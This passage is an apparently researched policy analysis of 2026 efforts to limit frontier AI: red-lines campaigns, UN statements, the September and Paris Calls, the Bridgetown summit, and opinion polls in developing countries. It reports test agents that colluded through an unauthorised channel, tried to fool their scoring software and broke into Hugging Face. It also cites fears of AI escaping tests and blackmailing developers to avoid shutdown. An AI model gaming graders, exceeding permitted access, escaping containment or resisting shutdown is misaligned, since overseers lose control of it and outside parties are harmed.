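More than 200 prominent people backed the Call at the start, and support later grew to more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations. Signatories include Juan Manuel Santos and Francisco Sagasti, former presidents of Colombia and Peru; Pachocki of OpenAI, who proposed limits based on perplexity a year later; and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Groups from Bangladesh, Brazil, The Gambia, Nepal and Nigeria also joined. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, the Call shows what individuals and organisations want but does not commit any government.

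The text contains no list of prohibitions. The organisers say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", because their definition "will have to be the result of scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They do offer examples, sorted into uses and behaviours, and the list seems to have grown. Gabriel Wang, who works for a group that helps civil society use AI, did not mention children's safety or persuasion when describing the examples in CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, but both were on the site by July 2026.

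| Example | Organisers' heading | What governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | Use | A non-binding General Assembly resolution, with no votes from nuclear-armed states |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Two more years of talks on an instrument that may not bind anyone |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | UNESCO's voluntary text of 2021, and national laws with exceptions for police |
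| Undisclosed impersonation | Use | Disclosure and labelling rules in some countries |
| Sexual images of children and hidden manipulation of minors | Use | An EU ban on AI systems that make such images |
| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Some national bans on manipulation, at any level of ability |
| Uncontrolled release of powerful hacking agents | Behaviour | No international ban |
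| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Older treaties on biological and chemical weapons, with no separate AI ban |
| Self-replication or self-improvement without permission | Behaviour | No international ban |
| Systems that people cannot switch off | Behaviour | No international ban |

Governments have done far more about the uses than about the behaviours, partly because diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons and surveillance years before the Call. Companies have gone further than governments on some behaviours. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires the company to halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

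The two headings also overlap. The persuasion example is a use ban that applies only to systems better than human experts, and the hacking example is mainly about people's decision whether to release a system. The rule about switching systems off could be the hardest for open models to meet. If it required that somebody be able to stop every copy in the world, nobody could release an open model again. A university in Dakar could easily comply, however, if each operator only had to be able to stop its own copy.

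Some precedents on the campaign's site are narrower than the examples they support. The organisers describe the nuclear rule as already agreed by the United States and China. Their example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", but the two presidents affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

#### The campaign's timetable

The organisers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A consultation at the Geneva Dialogue in July would then produce a clear list, and either a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing ministers would start treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

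Governments endorsed no red lines in New Delhi and did not negotiate a list of them in Geneva. By early December they had not opened talks on a general treaty on AI red lines, and the only formal talks close to the Call's subject were on autonomous weapons.

The campaign did better at bringing people together. It reported six workshops in five countries within six months, with participants from governments including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the same six subjects came up independently every time:

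- help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive hacking
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Mass surveillance is missing, although it is one of the campaign's own examples and one of the few that would restrain governments at home. "Independently" may also be too strong, since the same campaign convened the workshops and had already published many of these ideas. Brazil and India were the only developing countries the campaign named among the governments represented, so the agreement may be weak evidence of what smaller countries want.

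### Türk's speech to the Human Rights Council

On 7 September 2026, UN rights chief Volker Türk took up the idea of red lines as he opened a session of the Human Rights Council. Of the Council's 47 member states, 34 are from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean. According to an automatic transcript, Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, shared the fear of people inside the industry that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said that AI that escapes a testing environment, or blackmails developers so that they won't turn it off, "is AI that is too powerful". He wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late.

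Türk said that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI companies and the countries in their supply chains should agree on red lines, but he didn't list them. He also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. Elsewhere in the speech, he called for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August.

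It isn't clear which developing countries he was inviting. Malaysia packages chips, the Democratic Republic of Congo mines minerals for electronics, and Kenyans label training data, so a broad reading of "supply chains" would include all three in the talks. A narrow reading would include the United States, China and a few makers of chips and machinery. Poorer countries would then get another set of rules they had little part in writing, a complaint Wagner made to the Security Council later that month.

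A week later, Türk made more specific proposals in an open letter, but they were for duties on governments and companies. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that he called companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He asked the countries that host the leading companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do and make companies check their effects on human rights. He wanted China and the United States in particular to align their rules, so that neither would attract companies by weakening its own. Other countries would benefit from such rules without having to do much.

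#### How developing countries responded

Türk's warning drew interest outside the rich countries. Raja (2026) put it in the headline of *UN*, a report for the Malaysia-based Third World Network. But of the first twelve delegations to speak when the Council's general debate resumed, only Morocco mentioned AI, alongside climate change and online hate speech, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). Other governments had more immediate worries. Iran spoke about American attacks, Cambodia about its border with Thailand and Lebanon about Israeli strikes.

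Those speeches are weak evidence of the delegations' views on AI. Each speaker had 90 seconds to answer an address that covered dozens of countries, and a dozen delegations are a small part of a long debate. Eritrea objected to states being placed on "a trajectory defined by Western countries", but it was talking about human rights scrutiny in general. It might well raise the same objection to AI rules that others wrote.

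The Council's formal decision is better evidence. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that countries had brought competing AI proposals to the session. On 6 October the Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first on AI and human rights, without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* No member from Africa, Asia or Latin America opposed the resolution strongly enough to force a vote.

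The resolution calls for a ban on AI applications that do not respect human rights, according to Kaya (2026) in *BM’den yapay zekâ uyarısı*. It also calls on states to ensure that people supervise AI-supported decisions and that responsibility for those decisions is clear. Developing countries got support for two of their usual requests: a place in international talks on AI rules and better access to digital infrastructure.

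A ban this general is easy to accept, because states already have a duty to respect human rights and each can decide which applications violate them. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the recognition that AI and its wealth are spread very unevenly, but regretted that the text did not sufficiently address surveillance. Many national AI laws have the same gap.

### Whether a mixed list helps

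A mixed list made it easier for people to join the Call. A former president who worries about weapons and a computer scientist who worries about self-replicating software could both sign it without accepting each other's exact rule. If the organisers had insisted on ten fixed prohibitions, the campaign might have lost supporters over each one. They also argue that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree.

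The Call has no required items, which becomes a drawback when governments respond to it. A foreign minister can praise red lines in New York while supporting only those that restrain other countries. Peru voted for human control over nuclear weapons, which it doesn't have, while its own AI regulation allows mass surveillance if a law permits it, and neither position conflicts with the Call.

So far, governments have mostly endorsed the easier items one at a time. The UN has never held a vote on banning self-replication, so the lack of endorsement for the harder items doesn't show that developing countries rejected them. A well-worded ban would be a small burden for nearly all of these countries. It is probably absent from UN resolutions more because its promoters have mainly been scientists and campaigners than because African or Latin American countries resisted it.

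A treaty could keep the mixed list and still make selective support harder. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires each state that joins to accept at least two of its protocols. That rule let countries join with few commitments, and some took a long time to accept more. The United States joined in 1995 with two protocols and accepted three more only in 2009. An AI treaty could instead require every member to accept at least one prohibition that restrains its own police, army or companies. Some governments would stay out, but joining would be better evidence of a government's support than a speech about red lines.

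## The 2026 calls for control of frontier AI from world leaders and from Bridgetown

The proposals to ban superintelligence came from scientists, campaigners and companies. Governments made their own request on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and its signatories included the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. A meeting in Paris and a summit in Barbados produced similar texts in November. All three are requests for more control over the most capable models, but none would stop a company from building one.

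### The three demands of the September Call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) would fit on a single page. Its signatories warn that frontier models pose serious risks if nobody manages them properly, and insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They make one demand of companies, one of governments and regional organisations, and one of UN member states as a group.

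The signatories say companies should write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. A company can make testing mandatory only for itself, so testing would become a legal duty only if a government legislated. The signatories also don't say what should happen to a model that does badly, so a developer could publish an alarming result and release the model the next day without departing from the text.

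The signatories call on governments and regional organisations to agree on common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. For a small country, the incident reports may be the most useful item in the text. If an AI agent found a way into a hospital's records in Oslo, a ministry in Nairobi that used the same software could fix the flaw before anything happened there. That would depend on details the signatories left for later, such as what counts as a serious incident and how soon a company or government must report it.

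The third demand, the most ambitious and most tentative, is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. This institution would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

That last phrase is the closest the signatories came to a capability cap. Suppose the institution set its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and a company's tests showed that its new model could do this. A cap would require the company to stop, whereas under the September Call the institution would invite governments to a meeting. The company could continue during the talks, and afterwards unless the governments agreed on something more. The signatories did not say where any threshold should lie or who would measure it. OpenAI's proposal two months later was stricter,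 because it set conditions for going past each limit.

Some news reports made the text sound tougher than it is. AFP wrote that leaders had urged "binding" safety measures (*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, The Jakarta Post, 2026), but the signatories never used that word. The Norwegian agency NTB wrote, in a summary reprinted by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (*Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026), that the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the original text, states meet when a model crosses the threshold, and they have not necessarily done anything wrong.

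The promise to poorer countries is just as cautious. The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a promise they would keep even if the gap stayed as wide as it is now. The demand about expertise and evaluation offers these countries more, because a health ministry needs both to judge a foreign model. It also meets part of the Group of 77's request in Geneva for concrete help in putting safety principles into practice. But the text does not mention chips, technology transfer or money.

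### Who signed

Five of the 20 countries behind the September Call at its launch were middle-income: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but these Group of 77 members are rich. The launch signatories included no low-income countries and none from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. Mexico and Brazil, which have pushed hardest for rules on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, were not among them.

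Türkiye's signature does not fit the common claim that developing countries prefer bans on uses of AI to limits on its capabilities. Earlier the same month, Türkiye had told the Geneva talks that it would not accept a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and it had abstained on AI in nuclear command. Yet its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, signed the September Call, which concerns control of the most capable models. Türkiye exports armed drones and has no frontier AI company, so it was more willing to support oversight of other countries' laboratories than a ban on weapons its own industry might sell. The Call also required much less of it than a treaty would.

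#### The absentees

India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together have more than two billion people, were missing at the launch. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed India among the large AI powers that had not signed, along with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. France joined a day later.

As the French example shows, an absence may mean only that a government needed more time. Nobody voted on the text, and it stayed open to leaders of other countries. India has a plausible reason to hesitate, since it hopes to build advanced models, and a threshold that now affects a few American and Chinese laboratories could one day affect an Indian one. But the United Arab Emirates has the same ambition and signed on the first day. Nigeria has no laboratory near any likely threshold, so its absence must have another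 explanation, perhaps that the organisers started with the governments they knew best.

#### Why the counts differ

Reports give at least four different counts of the September Call's signatories. The organisers' figure at launch was 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission and does not represent a country.

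Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission on 22 September. Either another country had joined overnight or Finland was counted twice. The list had grown to 26 countries plus von der Leyen by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), which also noted that the Commission president's signature does not commit every EU member. Italy and Poland, for instance, had not signed. On 28 September, Eriksen's *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026) still gave the number as 22 leaders, probably from the launch list.

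The latest total, which a UN envoy gave on 20 November, is 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The total came without names, so it does not show whether India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria has joined since September, but it does limit how many developing countries could have signed. Twelve countries, including France, joined after the launch. Even if the other eleven were all developing, only 16 developing countries would have signed, compared with more than 100 that voted for Mexico's resolution on nuclear command.

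That gap isn't a fair measure of how popular the two ideas are, because every UN member had to decide how to vote on Mexico's text, while governments could ignore the September Call without explaining themselves.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change governments' minds?

Governments tend to act sooner on harm they can already see, which has been one reason to expect more support for banning uses of AI than for capping its capabilities. The signatories of the September Call claimed that such harm was already visible, writing that they had recently "seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems.

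The best-known case was the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with some of the usual protections switched off. The AI agents were supposed to work separately but began exchanging messages through a shared space they had no permission to use. According to Perspektif, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, later found that about 1,200 agents had joined this space and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

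The agents were looking for ways to fool the software that scored their tests, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that software worked. They divided up jobs that none could manage alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to pass information to others. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, connected them to the attack the next day and made the connection public on 21 July.

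The September Call's first demand might not have prevented this, because the agents escaped during a test. More testing without better containment could give agents more chances to escape. A company's safety protocol could include containment rules, but the signatories specified only testing before release and outside evaluation. The incident reports in their second demand could at least have warned other laboratories afterwards.

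Among leaders who explained their own reasons, Stubb was the most direct about AI agents. In an interview summarised by Perspektif, he named cyberattacks by agents as one of three dangers, along with biological weapons and lethal attacks by AI-controlled weapons. Støre, who like Stubb leads a rich country, put more weight on warnings from the industry. He told NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

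There is less evidence from developing countries. William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and Maia Sandu of Moldova signed the text that mentions recent incidents, so they at least accepted that the incidents belonged in an argument for control. But the text presents the incidents as signs of a "serious risk" that needs managing. It does not describe damage in Nairobi or Pretoria, and the main victim in July was an AI company.

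Small states have more reason to feel exposed than that suggests. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited before the Barbados summit. If an agent got into the tax office's systems in a country with no such team, officials might not notice for weeks. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this could happen without anyone intending it. The incidents have given these governments recent, specific examples of the danger, but most still lack one from home like the faked photographs that prompted India to act against Grok.

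### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. AI companies signed it, which is its main difference from the September Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call at the meeting. All six had already joined the September Call. None is a low- or middle-income country, so at its launch the Paris Call was an agreement between rich states and companies based mostly in rich states. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

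The companies promised mechanisms to shut their models down, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves developers much discretion over testing. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so OpenAI and Mistral could both honour it while accepting very different levels of danger. Unlike the September Call, it does not propose an institution that would bring governments together when a model passes a threshold.

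Membership grew quickly. By 20 November, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers, and three days later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Macron also suggested making agreement to the principles a condition of market access. That would put pressure on companies to sign a voluntary text, because those that refused could lose customers in every participating country. Unless the rule applied only to frontier models, it could also hurt, for example, a start-up in Ghana that wanted to sell software in Europe but couldn't afford outside testing.

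### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The World Bank classes Barbados as high-income, but the country belongs to the Group of 77 and has fewer than 300,000 people, so it shares developing countries' difficulty in buying a powerful technology from companies far richer than itself. The organisers expected about 150 participants, some of them online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They left military AI off the agenda and did not plan a negotiated outcome.

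The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted stronger institutions to handle AI risks and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. That initiative is probably the September Call, since Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call.

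Governments did not negotiate the Call to Action, so it can't show which of them support which part. It is better evidence of what a small developing state and the UN proposed when they set the agenda themselves. They asked for control of frontier models and for investment in the same text, and nobody there seems to have treated control as a threat to investment.

#### Mottley's right to switch off a model

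In a public conversation with Guterres, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, was asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she said that being able to say "that's it. No more" had to be "a condition of the sale".

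Mottley wants the buyer to be able to cut off the seller, whereas the old complaint about technology denial was that sellers cut off buyers. Her proposal also differs from the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call, which the company would control.

The right would be technically simple to exercise over a model that runs on a company's own computers, because Barbados could require the seller to close every Barbadian account on request. But hospitals and tax offices that had built their work around the model would then lose it. A government that wanted to use the right would need a second supplier or staff who remembered how to work without the model. If a business had downloaded an open model, there would be no seller to call, and the police would have to tell each user to stop.

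A switch that cuts off customers' accounts in one country would not have helped much in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's tests, because it does not stop agents that arrive from elsewhere. Liability fits that case better, because a bank that was attacked could claim its losses wherever the attack began. The bank would still need a court that could make a Californian company pay. Barbados could also require the company, as a condition of the sale, to accept local courts and keep insurance.

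Companies might give up such a small market rather than accept the conditions. Mottley acknowledged that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Fifteen Caribbean governments would be harder to ignore than one if they all wrote the same conditions into their contracts. If Brazil or India adopted the conditions, they could become standard.

#### Testing in local languages and shared chips

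Just before the summit, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief recommending that countries test AI systems in their own languages. Models still perform much worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A chatbot that refuses in English to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine might recommend it in Haitian Creole, and its developer in California might never find out.

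That lets developing countries do something for AI safety that the leading companies cannot easily do themselves. It also gives practical meaning to the September Call's promise of "trusted evaluation" in all regions, since an evaluator who doesn't speak Yoruba can't do much to check a model that Nigerian nurses use in Yoruba.

The computing power for such tests could come from the shared regional pools of chips that participants proposed. Governments, businesses and philanthropists would together pay for the pools, which are meant to give every country a basic level of access. Nobody has announced a size or a budget, and the proposal includes no equivalent of the fixed contributions and shared votes behind the Montreal Protocol's fund.

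A regional pool would also fit some limits on AI much better than others. A pool of 1,000 H100 chips could do enough computation in about a month to reach the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans all training. If poorer countries were promised such a pool and MIRI's limits were then adopted, they could test and run models but could hardly train large ones. The thresholds in the September Call would not conflict with a pool, because they do not forbid anything.

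#### Guterres's request for a framework

At the end of the summit, Guterres asked UN members to develop an AI risk management framework within a year. It would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply it on their own. He also wanted governments to learn from near misses as well as serious incidents, much as airlines do.

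Gill had already told reporters that the document would be "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and Guterres's office stressed that no single model would suit everyone. This flexibility preserves the "policy space" that the Group of 77 values. But unless the promised help arrives, a country with four AI specialists would have to turn a general framework into working rules on its own.

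Guterres went further than the framework when asked what people should take away from the summit, saying that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would be a cap on capabilities that rises as safety methods improve, similar to the one OpenAI's leaders proposed a week later. But he did not ask governments to make it a rule. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to see the framework through.

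Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly told the summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. The two remarks are consistent if the first is about the newest models and the second about those that already exist. This position also suits Microsoft's commercial interests, since the company sells existing models.

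| | September Call | Paris Call | Bridgetown summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers at launch | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries and 10 companies | The UN, Barbados and other participants |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Common methods, with tests in local languages |
| Serious incidents | Shared reports | Shared alerts | Openness about incidents and near misses |
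| Limit on ability | None; a meeting of states at undefined thresholds | None | None |
| Main offer to poorer countries | Expertise and trusted evaluation | None among Macron's three priorities | Investment and shared regional chips |

### The criticism that these texts bind nobody

Norwegian academics quickly dismissed the September Call. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told Eriksen that it contained no treaty, no obligation and no means of punishing anyone. He called it a promise to want to make rules rather than actual rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that Støre's signature does not determine what an American company researches or develops. Goodwin did not oppose regulation and said such appeals might do some good in the long run, but he thought Europe also needed to innovate more while the race continued.

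The Paris Call met the same objection even though companies had signed it. CeSIA, the French group that helps run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the Paris Call lacked effective enforcement.

Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, partly agreed with the critics when an interviewer asked him what an appeal changes, replying with roughly "You may well ask." But he argued that a few companies in a few countries control frontier research while everyone lives with the consequences, so a country like Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen do not report him claiming that the text would restrain anyone by itself. Støre accepted that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

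The critics are right about the law. The September Call is more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised the need to cooperate on the risks of advanced models. But it is a step back in one respect, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, joined that declaration and did not sign the Call.

Goodwin's point about American companies is only partly right. Norway can't tell OpenAI what to study, but both Norway and Kenya can refuse to buy a model that no independent evaluator has examined. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the European Commission have more customers to offer. If all the signatories made the first demand a condition of purchase, it would reach most frontier developers without a treaty. That would not cover what a company does with models it never sells, which is a serious gap, since the July attack began in an internal test.

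Signing required almost nothing of Kenya or South Africa and did not oblige them to change what they buy. Their signatures show that they do not object to stronger oversight of frontier models, including talks when a model becomes unusually capable, but not that either would accept a rule that kept such a model off the market.

According to Stanciuc, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had not signed the September Call when it appeared, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil and Indonesia, three of the four large developing countries missing from the launch list. Those three would have to take a position on such an agreement. The fourth, Nigeria, would be represented only through the African Union.

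## What surveys of the public show

Citizens of developing countries may want something different from what their governments support at the UN. Pollsters have often asked them about their hopes and fears for AI, but much less often about bans. The answers suggest that they are on average more hopeful than people in rich countries, and that most also want more regulation. There appears to be no published poll asking people across several developing countries whether governments should ban superintelligence.

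### Hopes and worries

People in Asia and Latin America are more likely than others to be excited about products that use AI and to expect more benefits than drawbacks, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries. Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. Across all the countries, almost as many people said AI excited them as said it made them nervous, and many felt both. Expectations are especially high in Southeast Asia, where more than 80 percent of respondents in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand thought AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026).

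The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, let people say they felt both emotions equally. It surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025 and interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer ones, so it also reached people who are never online. The table uses figures from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). The last column is what remains after the three answers about feelings.

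| Country | Had heard a lot about AI | Had heard nothing | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 14% | 35% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 32% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Kenya | 12% | 49% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% |
| South Africa | 30% | 34% | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 43% | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
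| Mexico | 19% | 27% | 35% | 47% | 13% | 5% |
| Brazil | 22% | 30% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| United States | 47% | 5% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |

Indians worry much less about AI than Americans do, but they are not much more excited about it. About a quarter of Indian adults gave no answer, compared with 2 percent of Americans. Half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI. Many of these people have no settled view of AI, let alone of a treaty to restrict it.

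Brazilians were almost as worried as Americans in Pew's survey. But GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that Brazil was the fourth most optimistic of 15 countries, behind Nigeria, Vietnam and India, when the British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 2026 whether AI would make society better or worse. Both results can be right, since a person might expect AI to improve hospitals and still feel uneasy about having more of it in daily life. The later date and a different kind of sample could also explain part of the gap.

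Losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears in the Public First poll, along with losing jobs and misuse by criminals. This is weak evidence that ordinary people, and not only researchers, care about what very capable systems might do. But the ranking combines all 15 countries, eight of them rich, so it doesn't show whether Nigerians or Indians share the fear.

### Polls on particular uses

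Autonomous weapons have the longest polling record. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents judged three lethal and three non-lethal military uses of AI. In each set of three, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a person's approval in another and acted alone in the third. Lethal force without human control had the least support in every country, although people were fairly accepting of the other uses. China was the only developing country in the study, and it is a leading military power, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in countries such as Peru or Ghana.

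An older Ipsos poll, from late 2020, covered more developing countries. It asked internet users in 28 countries about weapons that would choose and attack targets in war without human intervention, and about three in five opposed them. Opposition was above average in Mexico and Türkiye, but in India more respondents supported the weapons than opposed them. Indian opinion was therefore closer to the Indian government's later position in Geneva than Turkish opinion was to the Turkish government's. The poll is now six years old, and the war in Ukraine has since made armed drones familiar to news audiences.

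No comparable poll appears to exist on banning mass surveillance. People in developing countries do worry about privacy. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports an online survey of 16 countries in early 2025, in which 98 percent of Kenyans and 95 percent of Indians and South Africans were concerned about their privacy online. But 45 percent of the Kenyan and South African respondents, taken together, thought AI would increase personal privacy, and only 33 percent thought it would reduce it. Perhaps respondents were thinking more of criminals than of the police. *Globally, People Expect AI to Increase Fake News and Information* (Theodule, 2024) summarises an earlier survey in which many people around the world expected AI to increase government surveillance. Some of them might welcome that, for example if they live in a city with a high murder rate.

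The evidence on deepfakes is better. In October 2024, YouGov and its partners surveyed 33 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa, for The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank. No more than 38 percent of respondents in any country approved of deepfakes of politicians, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article the think tank's director wrote for FIRE, an American free-speech group. When asked who should regulate such tools, respondents in every country except Taiwan most often chose governments and technology companies together.

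The same respondents would restrict much more than fraud. In every country, fewer than half supported letting AI produce material that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. The director regards this as a danger to free speech, and the Indian case over the video of Modi's mother shows why. A government that removed a satirical video would probably have public support, though it might lose that support once people saw which videos it removed.

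People who disapprove of deepfakes do not necessarily want to outlaw them, and many respondents may have been hearing about them for the first time. In a 21-country survey published in 2024, which included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, only 30 percent of people already knew about deepfakes, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*.

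Mandatory disclosure of AI use is popular almost everywhere. In Ipsos's annual survey for 2025, roughly four in five people agreed that products and services that use AI should have to disclose it. This is support for a disclosure rule rather than a ban on impersonation.

### Superintelligence and the word "until"

The polls on banning superintelligence come from rich countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent of US adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and only 5 percent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for such a pause and published the poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin also reports 64 percent, but for the slightly different view that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it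 is safe and controllable.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, less than half the share who want a pause.

In a 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, support for restricting AI varied with the wording of the question, even among the same people. Of those polled, 87 percent supported laws requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60 percent supported banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. At least a quarter of the sample therefore wanted proof of safety but did not back a ban. Campaigners could use the first figure to show support for strict control, and AI companies could cite the second as evidence of hesitation.

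Suppose a pollster puts three questions to a teacher in Lagos who has 60 pupils in a class:

- Should companies wait to release very powerful AI until experts have proved it safe? She says yes, as she would about a new medicine.
- Should governments ban AI that is smarter than people? She says no, because she would like a better tutor for her pupils.
- Should governments ban it if that also made chips harder for Nigerian companies to buy? She says no, more firmly.

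Her views have not changed between the questions. The word "until" lets her support safety without giving up anything for good, while "ban" sounds permanent, and the third question describes what she would lose under one. None of the American or British questions mentions a loss that would matter to her, so 64 percent should not be used as an estimate for Nigeria.

Hampson and colleagues came closer to measuring how people in developing countries view AI's capability itself. They described three kinds of AI to 13,515 people in 16 countries. Fifty-one percent trusted AI built for narrow tasks, 46 percent trusted AI as capable as people at most tasks, and 40 percent trusted AI that surpasses people at nearly all of them. Trust fell as capability rose, but only by 11 points. The published results combine all the countries, so they don't show whether trust falls more in Kenya than in Canada.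 Someone who trusts narrow AI could still want to ban some uses of it, such as policing.

No pollster seems to have tested whether people in developing countries prefer use bans to capability caps. That would require asking the same people about both, in equally strict words and with the costs stated. Comparing the deepfake results from 33 countries with the American figure for superintelligence would not be a fair test, because different people answered different questions in different years. Public opinion research therefore offers no direct evidence for or against the common claim about developing countries on this point.

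### People whom online surveys miss

Most multi-country polls on AI recruit respondents online because it is cheap and fast. This leaves out few people in Germany but a large part of the population in India, Nigeria and South Africa, where the people who can be reached online are more urban, better educated and better off than the rest. Pollsters usually set quotas to get the right proportions of women, older people and people with little schooling. But a 60-year-old farmer who belongs to an online survey panel is probably unlike most farmers of that age.

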